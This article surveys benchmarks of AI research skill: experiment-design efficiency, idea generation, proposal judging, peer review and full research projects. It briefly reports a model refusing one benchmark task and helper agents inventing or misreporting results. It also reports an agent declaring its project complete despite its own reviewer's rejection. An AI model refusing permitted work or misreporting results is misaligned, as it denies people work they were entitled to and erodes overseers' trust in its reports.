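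A tiny difference in score can also produce a large difference in the compute multiplier. Suppose a model and an expert both make almost all their progress in the first 20 hours and finish with nearly equal scores. If the model finishes slightly ahead, it passed the expert's final score at about hour 20, and its multiplier is 2. If it finishes slightly behind, its multiplier is 0.5. Averaging over many runs evens out these chance differences, but they add to the spread of the results.

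The figure for Opus 5.5 also comes partly from a conversion. Once a model has passed the best expert, a direct comparison shows only how early it did so. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and converted the result into human units, using models they could measure against both humans and Opus 5.0. The conversion rates between their reference points differ by up to a factor of nine between tasks.

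### Why the interval is so wide

A model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, and there are few tasks to average over. Opus 5.5 has results for only seven, because it refused to do the eighth. Suppose a model's multipliers on seven tasks were 0.6, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 12. TasteVal combines tasks with a geometric mean, which here is the seventh root of the product:

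(0.6 × 1 × 1.5 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 12)^(1/7) = 324^(1/7) ≈ 2.3

Without the best task the mean would be 1.7, and without the worst it would be 2.9. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the interval by drawing 1,000 new sets of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and taking the mean of each. Some sets include the best task three times and leave out the worst. Running the same tasks more often would therefore narrow the interval very little. Adding new tasks would help, but halving the interval's width on a logarithmic scale would take about four times as many tasks.

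The interval also omits uncertainty from the choice of experts, because every draw keeps the human results fixed. A different 24 experts might have performed better or worse. The lower limit of 1.15 is therefore stronger evidence that Opus 5.5 beat these experts on tasks like these than that it would beat experts in general.

### Cost and working conditions

Including the Coder and the chip, an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Most of the expert cost was salary, at $119 an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending for four tasks, and on these Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money. They saw no budget at which switching to people would have made sense, and no clear sign that experts would have caught up with more computing time.

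On METR's NanoGPT test, by contrast, experts were better value than any agent once spending passed about $3,000. Opus 5.5 is newer than the agents in that test, but it also worked on fresh problems, which suit agents best according to METR's apple-picking model.

A model can score above or below humans depending on how long it reasons. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. In another version of the test, Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep working while experiments ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began to write down numerical predictions before seeing results, and to list in advance the signs that would make it stop an experiment. Its computing efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and it cost 53 per cent more to run, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so there may have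 been no gain.

The set-up may have held the experts back. The best expert runs had an average of 5.6 experiments rejected, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions were too vague. Across all the experts, the rejection rate fell by 69 per cent between the first ten hours of computing and the last ten, so they were probably still learning how to write for the Coder. Rejected experiments used no computing time, which reduces the disadvantage. But experts who normally write and inspect their own code could not do so here, and they could not use AI to help them think.

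Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether the split held back a model. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it worked through the Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself, which is no real difference. They don't report a similar check for people.

### When nobody supplies the score

TasteVal gives the Researcher a reliable score after each finished solution, but people developing new AI methods often have to work out how to measure progress. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057.

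Withholding the scoring rule roughly halved the multiplier, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Opus 5.0 kept 49 per cent of its multiplier, with an interval from 19 to 104 per cent. The experts never tried the tasks without the scoring rule and might have lost as much, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how Opus 5.0 compares with people under the same conditions.

Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted scores on the hidden test poorly.

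### New methods and noisy results

To see whether the models had new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web access sort 540 of the solutions that models chose to submit into four classes:

- Tuned: a known recipe with adjusted settings
- Composed: a new combination of published parts
- Modified: at least one borrowed part with a changed structure
- Invented: at least one part that does not exist in the literature

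None of the 540 experiments was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 others from the most successful runs. Among the experts' submissions, 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent composed, 8 per cent modified and none invented.

The human sample is too small to show much about how often experts invent methods. The 8 per cent figure for humans represents only about two of the 24 submissions. Even if experts invented a method in one attempt out of ten, the chance of seeing none in 24 independent attempts would be 0.9²⁴, or 8 per cent. The result for the models is firmer, because if they invented a method in just one attempt out of 100, the chance of seeing none in 540 would be less than one in 200. The comparison does show that neither experts nor models needed to invent a method to do well within 40 hours of computing.

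The experts were better than the models at judging whether a result meant anything. Two training runs with the same settings can give different scores because of random choices made during training. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random choices. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

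Suppose the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a Researcher tries 20 changes that do nothing. The best of the 20 will look like an improvement of about 0.019 on average. An expert who has measured the variation would know to repeat that run, while a Researcher who hasn't may spend the next ten experiments building on a change that did nothing. Models could beat the experts despite this weakness partly because TasteVal's designers chose tasks with little noise in the scoring. This weakness would probably do more harm in fields such as biology, where repeated experiments can disagree widely.

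### Predicting results before running the experiment

A Researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Suppose one idea in five works and each test takes two hours of computing, so finding a good idea takes ten hours on average. If the Researcher could rule out half of the bad ideas in advance without losing any good ones, the average would fall to six hours, which is a compute multiplier of about 1.7.

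Results for earlier models were mixed. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that off-the-shelf versions of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at picking which of two research ideas would work, even with a tool for finding related papers. The paper concludes that it matters how a model's ability is drawn out. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports that in other studies, models picked the better of two options more often than chance. It sets a harder task, in which models predict the actual score after each of 288 ideas. It also notes that an agent's early choices shape its later experiments, so a wrong guess does more harm over time.

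Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs. Each model saw the task, a description of the next experiment and the scores of earlier ones. To calculate the error, Jaffe and Sherburn divided the size of the miss by how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next in that run. If scores had typically changed by 0.04, a prediction that missed by 0.02 would have an error of 0.5.

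| Method of prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the run's last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the run's best score so far | 0.561 |
| Perfect knowledge of the average result | At least 0.211 |

The last row is the noise floor, the error even a perfect forecaster would make because the same experiment doesn't always give the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated it by running 24 experiments nine more times each. Their estimate is a minimum because it leaves out differences in how the Coder might carry out the same instructions. The best models had closed about half of the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the floor, which puts their error at around 0.41. No people took this test, so it can't show whether models predict better than people.

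*SciPredict* compares AI models with human experts at predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Without web search, frontier models predicted between 14 and 26 per cent of results correctly, and experts about 20 per cent. The experts were better at judging which results they could predict. They were right 80 per cent of the time on questions they had rated as most predictable, and 5 per cent of the time on those they had rated as impossible to predict. The models' ratings did not track their accuracy in this way. For planning experiments, this difference in judgement matters more than the near tie in accuracy, because a researcher has to know which predictions are reliable enough to replace a test.

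### Taste or optimisation

One can dispute whether TasteVal measures taste at all. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal covers only tactical taste, and a sceptic could argue that even this is just optimisation of a metric, since the Researcher can try things, watch the score and keep whatever raises it.

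Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this. They write that the strongest submissions used no novel ideas or surprising borrowings from other fields, and that progress has come from "shallow and moderate optimization". The drop in the multiplier when they withheld the scoring rule, if real, supports the same conclusion.

But a Researcher gains little on these tasks by adjusting settings and watching the score. Older models such as o1 typically did that with their first working solution and scored far below the experts. Among the labelled runs, most of those with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned solutions, while most of those above it were composed ones. The Coder was the same throughout, so the better results must have come largely from better requests. The experts were also working towards a visible score, so if that means the test doesn't measure taste, the human results don't measure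 it either.

The benchmark sets its zero point at a weak solution and has no comparison with a standard program that searches automatically for better settings. Giving such a program the same 40 hours would help to settle the matter by showing how much of the score needs any judgement.

It is fair to conclude that the best AI now designs experiments more efficiently than good specialists when the problem is fixed, progress is easy to measure, and each test takes little time and computing power. It is less clear how far this extends to the work of leading AI companies, because TasteVal's tasks need only one chip, scoring typically takes under ten minutes, and nobody has to coordinate with colleagues. A multiplier of 2 also means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip, not with half as many chips, because experiments run in parallel can't build on each other's results.

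Other evidence is less favourable to AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scored judgments of research proposals by their agreement with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 per cent, and people scored an estimated 77. In the middle scenario of the forecasting model that Lifland and colleagues use, AI's research taste in September 2026 is level with a median researcher's and well below that of the best expert on each task. Lifland and two of his co-authors on that forecast update had also supported TasteVal's design.

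Summaries of TasteVal tend to leave out its conditions. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report the claim, from analyses of experimental research taste, that AI's "ability to self-direct research" now exceeds a human expert baseline. In TasteVal, the models directed their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem, the measure of success and the budget.

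## Choosing research questions and judging other people's research

TasteVal gave its researchers a problem and a way to score the answer. Scientists who run a laboratory have to find the problem themselves, and they spend much of their time judging other people's proposals, drafts and arguments. These skills are harder to test. A program can check code in seconds, but it may take ten years to learn whether a research question was worth pursuing, and even then nobody knows what the same people would have found by working on something else. Most tests therefore rely on the current opinions of experts, who disagree with each other.

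The same difficulty is some reason to expect AI to be weaker here. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Newsroom America notes that this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as it is in choosing a research direction. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog also finds that models are typically worse at tasks whose results nobody can check by experiment or mathematics.

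### Ideas before and after someone tries them

In the best-known early experiment, reviewers rated AI's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, with average scores of 5.64 and 4.84 out of 10. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 researchers who work on language technology. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research idea, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide who had written them, and 79 researchers scored them blind.

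The human baseline was fairly modest. Most of the writers thought of their idea on the spot, and they typically rated it as about average for them.

The AI's lead disappeared in a second experiment by the same three researchers, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned ideas to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. When reviewers scored the papers blind, the scores for the AI's ideas had fallen more than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and excitement. The human ideas now scored slightly higher on several measures.

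Both studies used models that are now obsolete, so their results are weak evidence of how good AI's ideas are today. But the studies show that a proposal can impress reviewers because they can't yet see what is wrong with it, for example that the experiment needs data nobody has or that the method only works on the example in the text. This is a reason to be cautious about newer tests in which nobody carries out the proposals.

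### SnyderBench

Hall and Myers published SnyderBench in November 2026. It compares AI's proposals with the work of one very successful political economist, Jim Snyder, who was one of Hall's doctoral advisers and is a frequent co-author.

Hall and Myers asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to each write 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each proposal had to pair an important question with a design that could answer it. They gave the models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. More than 260 of the 285 proposals were usable.

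Graders then saw pairs, each with one AI proposal and one condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models. The others were doctoral candidates in American politics, and Hall and Myers picked people who did not know Snyder's work well. They answered two questions about each pair:

- **Identification:** Which design would answer its own research question more convincingly?
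- **Contribution:** If nobody knew the answers yet, which proposal would teach us more about something important in American politics?

Hall and Myers also describe the second instruction in the opposite way, as assuming that the answers were already known. They were trying to deal with the fact that some of Snyder's findings have been public for decades, and only the version above would do that.

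Early models did badly on identification because they tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't. Those states differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the policy's effect. A natural experiment works better because something close to chance decided who was affected. For example, a researcher can compare districts where a candidate barely won with districts where a similar candidate barely lost.

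Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time, and later models kept losing for nearly two years. From January 2026, both the human and the AI graders preferred almost all new frontier models' designs to Snyder's published ones. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments. But graders still found the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

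#### Is the comparison fair?

The test of research design favours the models in some ways. Political scientists have raised their standards for showing cause and effect since Snyder's older papers appeared. A 2026 model has probably learned from that later work, and perhaps from studies that improved on Snyder's own, while Snyder had only the methods and data of the time. The models have therefore beaten the designs Snyder published, which is easier than beating the designs Snyder would propose today. Hall and Myers would like to run the models against ideas Snyder hasn't published yet, which would be a much better test.

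Snyder also had to make the designs work. A published study needs real records, enough cases and an effect that survives other researchers' objections, but an AI can propose an ideal comparison without anyone checking that the records exist.

The test favours Snyder on the value of the questions, because Hall and Myers chose highly cited papers, and one reason researchers cite a paper is that they find its question important. The models' ordinary proposals were compared with the most successful work of a long career. In Si's first experiment, by contrast, the human participants considered the ideas they submitted average. The same AI could easily beat the humans in Si's experiment and lose to Snyder in this test.

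The summaries of Snyder's papers showed the models what the field admires, but may also have drawn them towards subjects that Snyder had already covered.

There may also be a trade-off between the identification and contribution scores. Clean natural experiments are rare, and many answer only narrow questions. A model that starts from a clean design and looks for a question to fit it will tend to win on identification but lose on contribution. Nobody has tested whether the models did this, but asking them to design a study for a question someone else chose would help find out.

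Fifteen proposals per model is a small sample, and adding graders can't correct for a lucky or unlucky set of proposals. The shift across almost all 2026 models is much stronger evidence than any one model's win rate.

#### What the graders' disagreement means

The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were more valuable. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality may not be a meaningful concept in a field like theirs, in which case AI would have no standard to meet. They also wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person asked it. That preference can't easily explain the low scores, because the graders didn't know who had asked each question, unless they could guess.

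It may seem odd that graders who don't agree with each other could still favour Snyder overall, but this can happen. Suppose two graders each prefer Snyder's question in 75 per cent of pairs, for unrelated reasons. They will give the same verdict in

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent

of pairs, which is exactly what chance would produce given how often each one picks Snyder. The AI loses three to one on average, and yet one grader's verdict on a pair tells us nothing about the other's. Verdicts like these can show that Snyder's papers as a group have some general appeal that the AI's proposals lack. They can't show which of the AI's questions are the good ones, and that is what someone who wanted to use AI to find a topic would need to know.

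### Finding cases where researchers agree

Baig and colleagues dealt with disagreement among experts by looking for comparisons on which they do agree. Their benchmark, TASTE, tests how well a model judges proposals for AI safety research rather than how well it writes them.

The benchmark began with 93 proposals that people had presented in Anthropic's Fellows Program. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that could have prompted it, and the team added some questions of its own. Opus 4.6 then wrote new proposals answering these questions, so every proposal in the benchmark is AI-written.

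Four AI safety researchers judged the proposals for each question. They first scored each proposal alone, from 1 to 5, and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores. Two people who have just talked may agree only because one has given in to the other, so Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing a researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

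Before the discussions, researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, but others had misread a proposal, which a conversation can fix. After the discussions, agreement was 68 per cent for judgments that researchers had made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77 per cent.

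These percentages understate how good each researcher is. If researchers' mistakes are independent, the earlier formula for how often two graders agree can be turned round to give r, one researcher's chance of picking the better proposal, from the rate of agreement a:

r = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

| Judgments included | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 62% |
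| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 80% |
| Final 92 pairs | 77% | 87% |

The last column assumes that one proposal in each pair really is better. Researchers influenced by the same fashion in their field can agree with each other and all be wrong, and nobody has carried out these proposals to check.

On the same assumptions, a perfect judge would match the benchmark's answers about 87 per cent of the time, roughly ten points above the human estimate of 77 per cent. Claude Fable 5 had the best score of any model, 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about ten points, so it is well below the human estimate and barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both strong agents, scored close to chance.

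Baig and colleagues calculated the human figure in an unusual way. Often no single researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen member of the other pair of researchers. A more standard method, which uses only people who scored both proposals, also puts people ahead, at 83 per cent, but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, scoring 69 per cent. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about four of the remaining 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues suggest that when two proposals answer the same question, models may give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. An experienced researcher may prefer a proposal that departs from the question to pursue something more useful. It looks as though training could correct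 this, and Baig and colleagues expect future models to be able to close the gap.

TASTE also reaches 77 per cent by leaving out close calls. A committee that funds research can usually discard the weakest proposals quickly, and it spends most of its time choosing between proposals of similar quality. For those choices the 53 per cent figure may be more relevant, and a model would not have to be very good to match an additional committee member.

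### Designing evaluations and weighing arguments

In one judgement task in METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, models design new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers score the designs.

According to Newsroom America, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. According to the same article, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard of competence, because a design could be sound enough to pass without being one that METR would spend money on. On that reading, models have improved a great deal in a year but have not yet produced a design that METR wants.

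Neither statement compares models with people. METR's staff presumably discard many of their own ideas too, and "none useful" means little until we know how often people's designs would pass the same test. Staff could find out by scoring designs from people and models together, without knowing who produced each one.

METR (2026) found similar weaknesses in a more practical setting when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

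Models did worse than people on METR's second judgement task, which is to score philosophical arguments. The data probably come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a benchmark by the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR (2026) used LMCA in September to test Opus 5.5. The benchmark covers subjects such as decision theory and AI safety, in which experts disagree about the answer but can still judge whether a particular argument is good. According to Epoch AI, it has 560 short texts that each defend a position, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings.

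A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model that rates every argument too high by the same amount can still score 1.

Disagreement between experts also limits this score. Suppose each expert's rating of an argument combines the argument's real quality with an equal amount of personal noise, so that two experts' ratings correlate at 0.5. If a judge saw the real quality exactly, their ratings would correlate with a single expert's at √0.5, or about 0.71. A model that scored 0.6 would predict an expert's ratings better than another expert does, but less well than that perfect judge.

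A crossover on a test like this would therefore mean that the model agrees with experts more than they agree with each other. It could do so just by being less erratic than any one person. LMCA also has too few ratings per argument to measure agreement between experts precisely. Its 2,140 ratings cover 1,461 arguments, so more than half of the arguments must have only one rating.

### Reviewing papers

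Peer review is the only kind of judgement on which a study reports that AI clearly outperforms humans. In peer review, a journal asks other researchers to find faults in a paper and suggest improvements before it is published. Reviewers are usually unpaid and often slow, and they tend to disagree with each other.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI with human reviewers who had better reasons to try hard. The reviewers worked for rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on a draft before journal submission. The service has experts in the field choose the reviewers, pays the reviewers well, and tells them that good work may bring another paid assignment. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. The study covers 124 papers, mostly in the social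 sciences, and 134 human reviews written between 2019 and 2026.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. For the "matched" review, it got the paper and the instructions that human reviewers get, but no tools. For the "tuned" review, it got a prompt written for AI and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per paper.

Two kinds of judge then compared the AI and human reviews. The first was another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 chose the tuned AI review in 132 of 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice changed when the researchers swapped the order of the reviews.

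Claude won all 132 comparisons, but a single judge, GPT-5.5, decided every one. If GPT-5.5 is biased towards some feature that all of Claude's reviews share, such as covering every topic in turn, it will choose Claude every time, whether or not that feature helps an author. To address this risk, King and Worthington used a judge from a different developer and tested for a bias towards AI prose by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style.

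The human judgments are more persuasive. Three former journal editors each read ten pairs of reviews without knowing who had written which, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. If they had been guessing, the chance of a result at least that strongly in the AI's favor would be about one in 34,000. But the editors hadn't read the papers. They could tell which review was more thorough and constructive, but a confident criticism that misread the paper would look as good to them as a correct one.

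A separate check of the reviews' claims against the papers partly fills this gap. It found evidence against 57 of 1,039 assessed claims in the AI reviews (5.5 per cent) and 152 of 956 in the human reviews (15.9 per cent). This check used the matched reviews, so the low error rate and the 132 wins come from different versions of the AI reviewer. It also didn't measure how important each claim was, so a reviewer who made 20 correct remarks about wording but missed a fatal flaw would score very well.

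Earlier studies, which King and Worthington also cite, had mixed results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did about 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*. In another, two editors compared human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which were which, and rated the AI's higher on five of seven criteria.

Carnegie Mellon's CMU Paper Reviewer project used a stricter test, comparing AI with each paper's top-rated human reviewer. GPT-5.2, a model older than Opus 4.8, matched or beat that reviewer on 48.6 per cent of papers. If a paper had three human reviewers and the AI was exactly as good as each of them, the AI would come first a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 was therefore probably better than a typical reviewer, though counting ties as successes raised its score.

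Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, calls the Harvard study's methods flawed and thinks the study raises a more basic question about what science is for. King and Worthington disclose that they created and run rapidPeer. This conflict of interest would probably bias them against their finding, since the service is marketed on the quality of its human reviewers.

*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes the human reviewers as top experts. The study has evidence that their reviews were unusually good, but not that they were the best reviewers in their fields. It therefore supports the narrower claim that AI beats a typical well-paid expert at writing feedback on a social science draft.

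King and Worthington did not follow what authors did with that feedback, so it is still unknown whether it leads to better papers. A trial could randomly assign authors to receive an AI review or a human one, and have editors compare the revised papers with the originals.

Besides helping authors, reviews help journals decide what to publish, but RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on that decision. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the result as a limited demonstration that AI can help improve papers, but argues that publishing decisions still need an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts. Turner has reason to be impatient with the current system, since a paper Turner wrote with several colleagues about AI in peer review has been under review for more than six months, partly because a reviewer stopped responding.

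Even if an AI judges papers more accurately than a human reviewer, unusual but good papers could become harder to publish if every journal uses the same AI. Suppose a human reviewer wrongly rejects such a paper 30 per cent of the time, and an AI does so only 20 per cent of the time. If an author tries three journals with independent human reviewers, all three will reject the paper 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). If all three use the same AI and it gives the same verdict each time, they will all reject it 20 per cent of the time. King and Worthington also worry that widespread AI reviewing could narrow the range of views in research and give a few AI companies a great deal of influence over it. In the largest trial so far, the AAAI-26 conference on AI kept the human reviewers' independent opinions and added one labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers.

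## Carrying out a whole research project

Most tests of AI in research cover only one part of the work, such as reviewing papers, writing code or designing an experiment. Someone running a whole project also has to connect the parts, notice when the plan has failed and decide what to do instead, so an agent could do well on each part and still produce a bad paper.

### When errors multiply and when they don't

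The formula for reproducing a physics paper, P = pⁿ, also applies to new research. Suppose a project has six stages, from reading the literature to writing up, and an agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. If any mistake ruins the result, the project's chance of success is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent.

That is too pessimistic if the agent can repair its mistakes. If it catches and fixes a share c of them, each stage ends well with probability

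p + (1 − p)c

If c is 0.8, each stage ends successfully 98 per cent of the time, and the whole project succeeds 89 per cent of the time.

Some mistakes are much easier to catch than others. A program that crashes produces an error message, and a computer can check a formal proof, which helps explain how AI has solved some famous mathematical problems. But an experiment that is too small to settle anything produces no error message. Suppose an agent ends up right 99.5 per cent of the time on each of four engineering stages, but only half the time on each of two stages that need judgement. If all six stages must be right, the project succeeds 24.5 per cent of the time, and perfect engineering would raise that only to 25 per cent.

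Simple multiplication also leaves out the chance to start again. If one approach in four works and there is time to try five, a researcher who recognises each failure will find a working approach 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), compared with 25 per cent for one who sticks with the first approach.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of an agent. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of AI research tasks by Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, an agent running on GPT-5 improved on the starting solution in only one of 15 runs and finished 26.5 per cent of the sub-tasks on average. Yet in one run it surpassed the solution from a paper highlighted by a leading conference in 2025. If every run had a one in 15 chance of success, 15 runs would give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated runs help only if someone can tell which one succeeded, which is easy when the task has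 a score but hard when the question is open.

### The shadow evaluation

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question from a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

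The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers, but conference decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

Both papers in the study were NeurIPS submissions. The first was about whether researchers can break a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was about an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

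The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different developers. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus separate credit for running experiments. They could search the web, delegate work to other agents and get feedback from several AI reviewers.

| | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
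| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for matters such as a scaffold bug, the extension and a request for clearer writing. The literature reviews impressed the graders, who also noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

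The agents ran into trouble when their first ideas didn't work. The agent on the personality question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent on the alarm question tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the kind requested could work, which the grader called "a huge leap".

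A short calculation shows how little those failures proved. Suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that exactly one of the six approaches worked, and that a small test would detect a working approach only 30 per cent of the time. After six negative results, the chance that one of them works is still

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4) = 51 per cent

In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers. In terms of the earlier formula, the agents detected many of their mistakes of judgement but repaired few of them.

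One agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the other about 40 per cent, although both could check their spending at any time and had been encouraged to use what was left. One of the agents declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both final papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

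### How much two rejections can show

The sample is only two papers. Before the experiment, 12 of the study's co-authors estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a "weak accept", and their median answer was 30 per cent. If that was right and the two results were independent, both papers would fail 49 per cent of the time (0.7²), so the scores alone can't rule out a fairly useful success rate. The logs are better evidence, because the same kinds of failure recurred in two earlier trial runs and in a later run with a different model.

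The scaffold may have held the agents back. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. Unlike the first agent, this one spent its money too quickly. It used the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for larger experiments or writing. It did find realistic data, which the first agent had mostly done without, but it still made no new contribution.

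The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, which competed with their own work. They may have preferred their own approach or judged a machine more harshly. The AI reviewers had no such stake and also rejected the papers, though usually as "weak" rejects. Neither paper was good, so we don't know whether those reviewers would have accepted a good one. In a stronger design, other specialists would grade the agent's paper and a human paper on the same question without knowing which was which.

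Some of the study's lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge this could have influenced the design or their reading of the logs. They released the reviews and one of the two sets of logs so others could check.

There is also no human baseline with the same budget. The original research took months and used far more computing power, and no person attempted either question in six days. The agents fell short of the standard of a top conference, but a doctoral student might also have fallen short in the same time.

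Stronger models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's best model at the time because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The October study *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) went further and had a coding agent choose its own questions as well. The agent produced five complete papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as borderline or better for a workshop, where standards are lower, but below the level of a main conference. The reviewers gave low marks for novelty, and nobody had checked their ratings against human decisions.

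### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has tested newer models on work its staff do regularly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark tasks are often chosen because they are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. Epoch's tasks, which include planning research projects and designing graphics, require a model to gather context and use tools. Epoch grades the results by hand against the standards it applies to human work.

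In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent of the available marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models did any task to the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

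It is possible to score 82 per cent with no task up to standard because marks for separate features of a piece of work don't show whether it is usable. A report can have sound data, clear charts and correct calculations and still miss the main finding. An editor would then have to redo the analysis to find what was missing.

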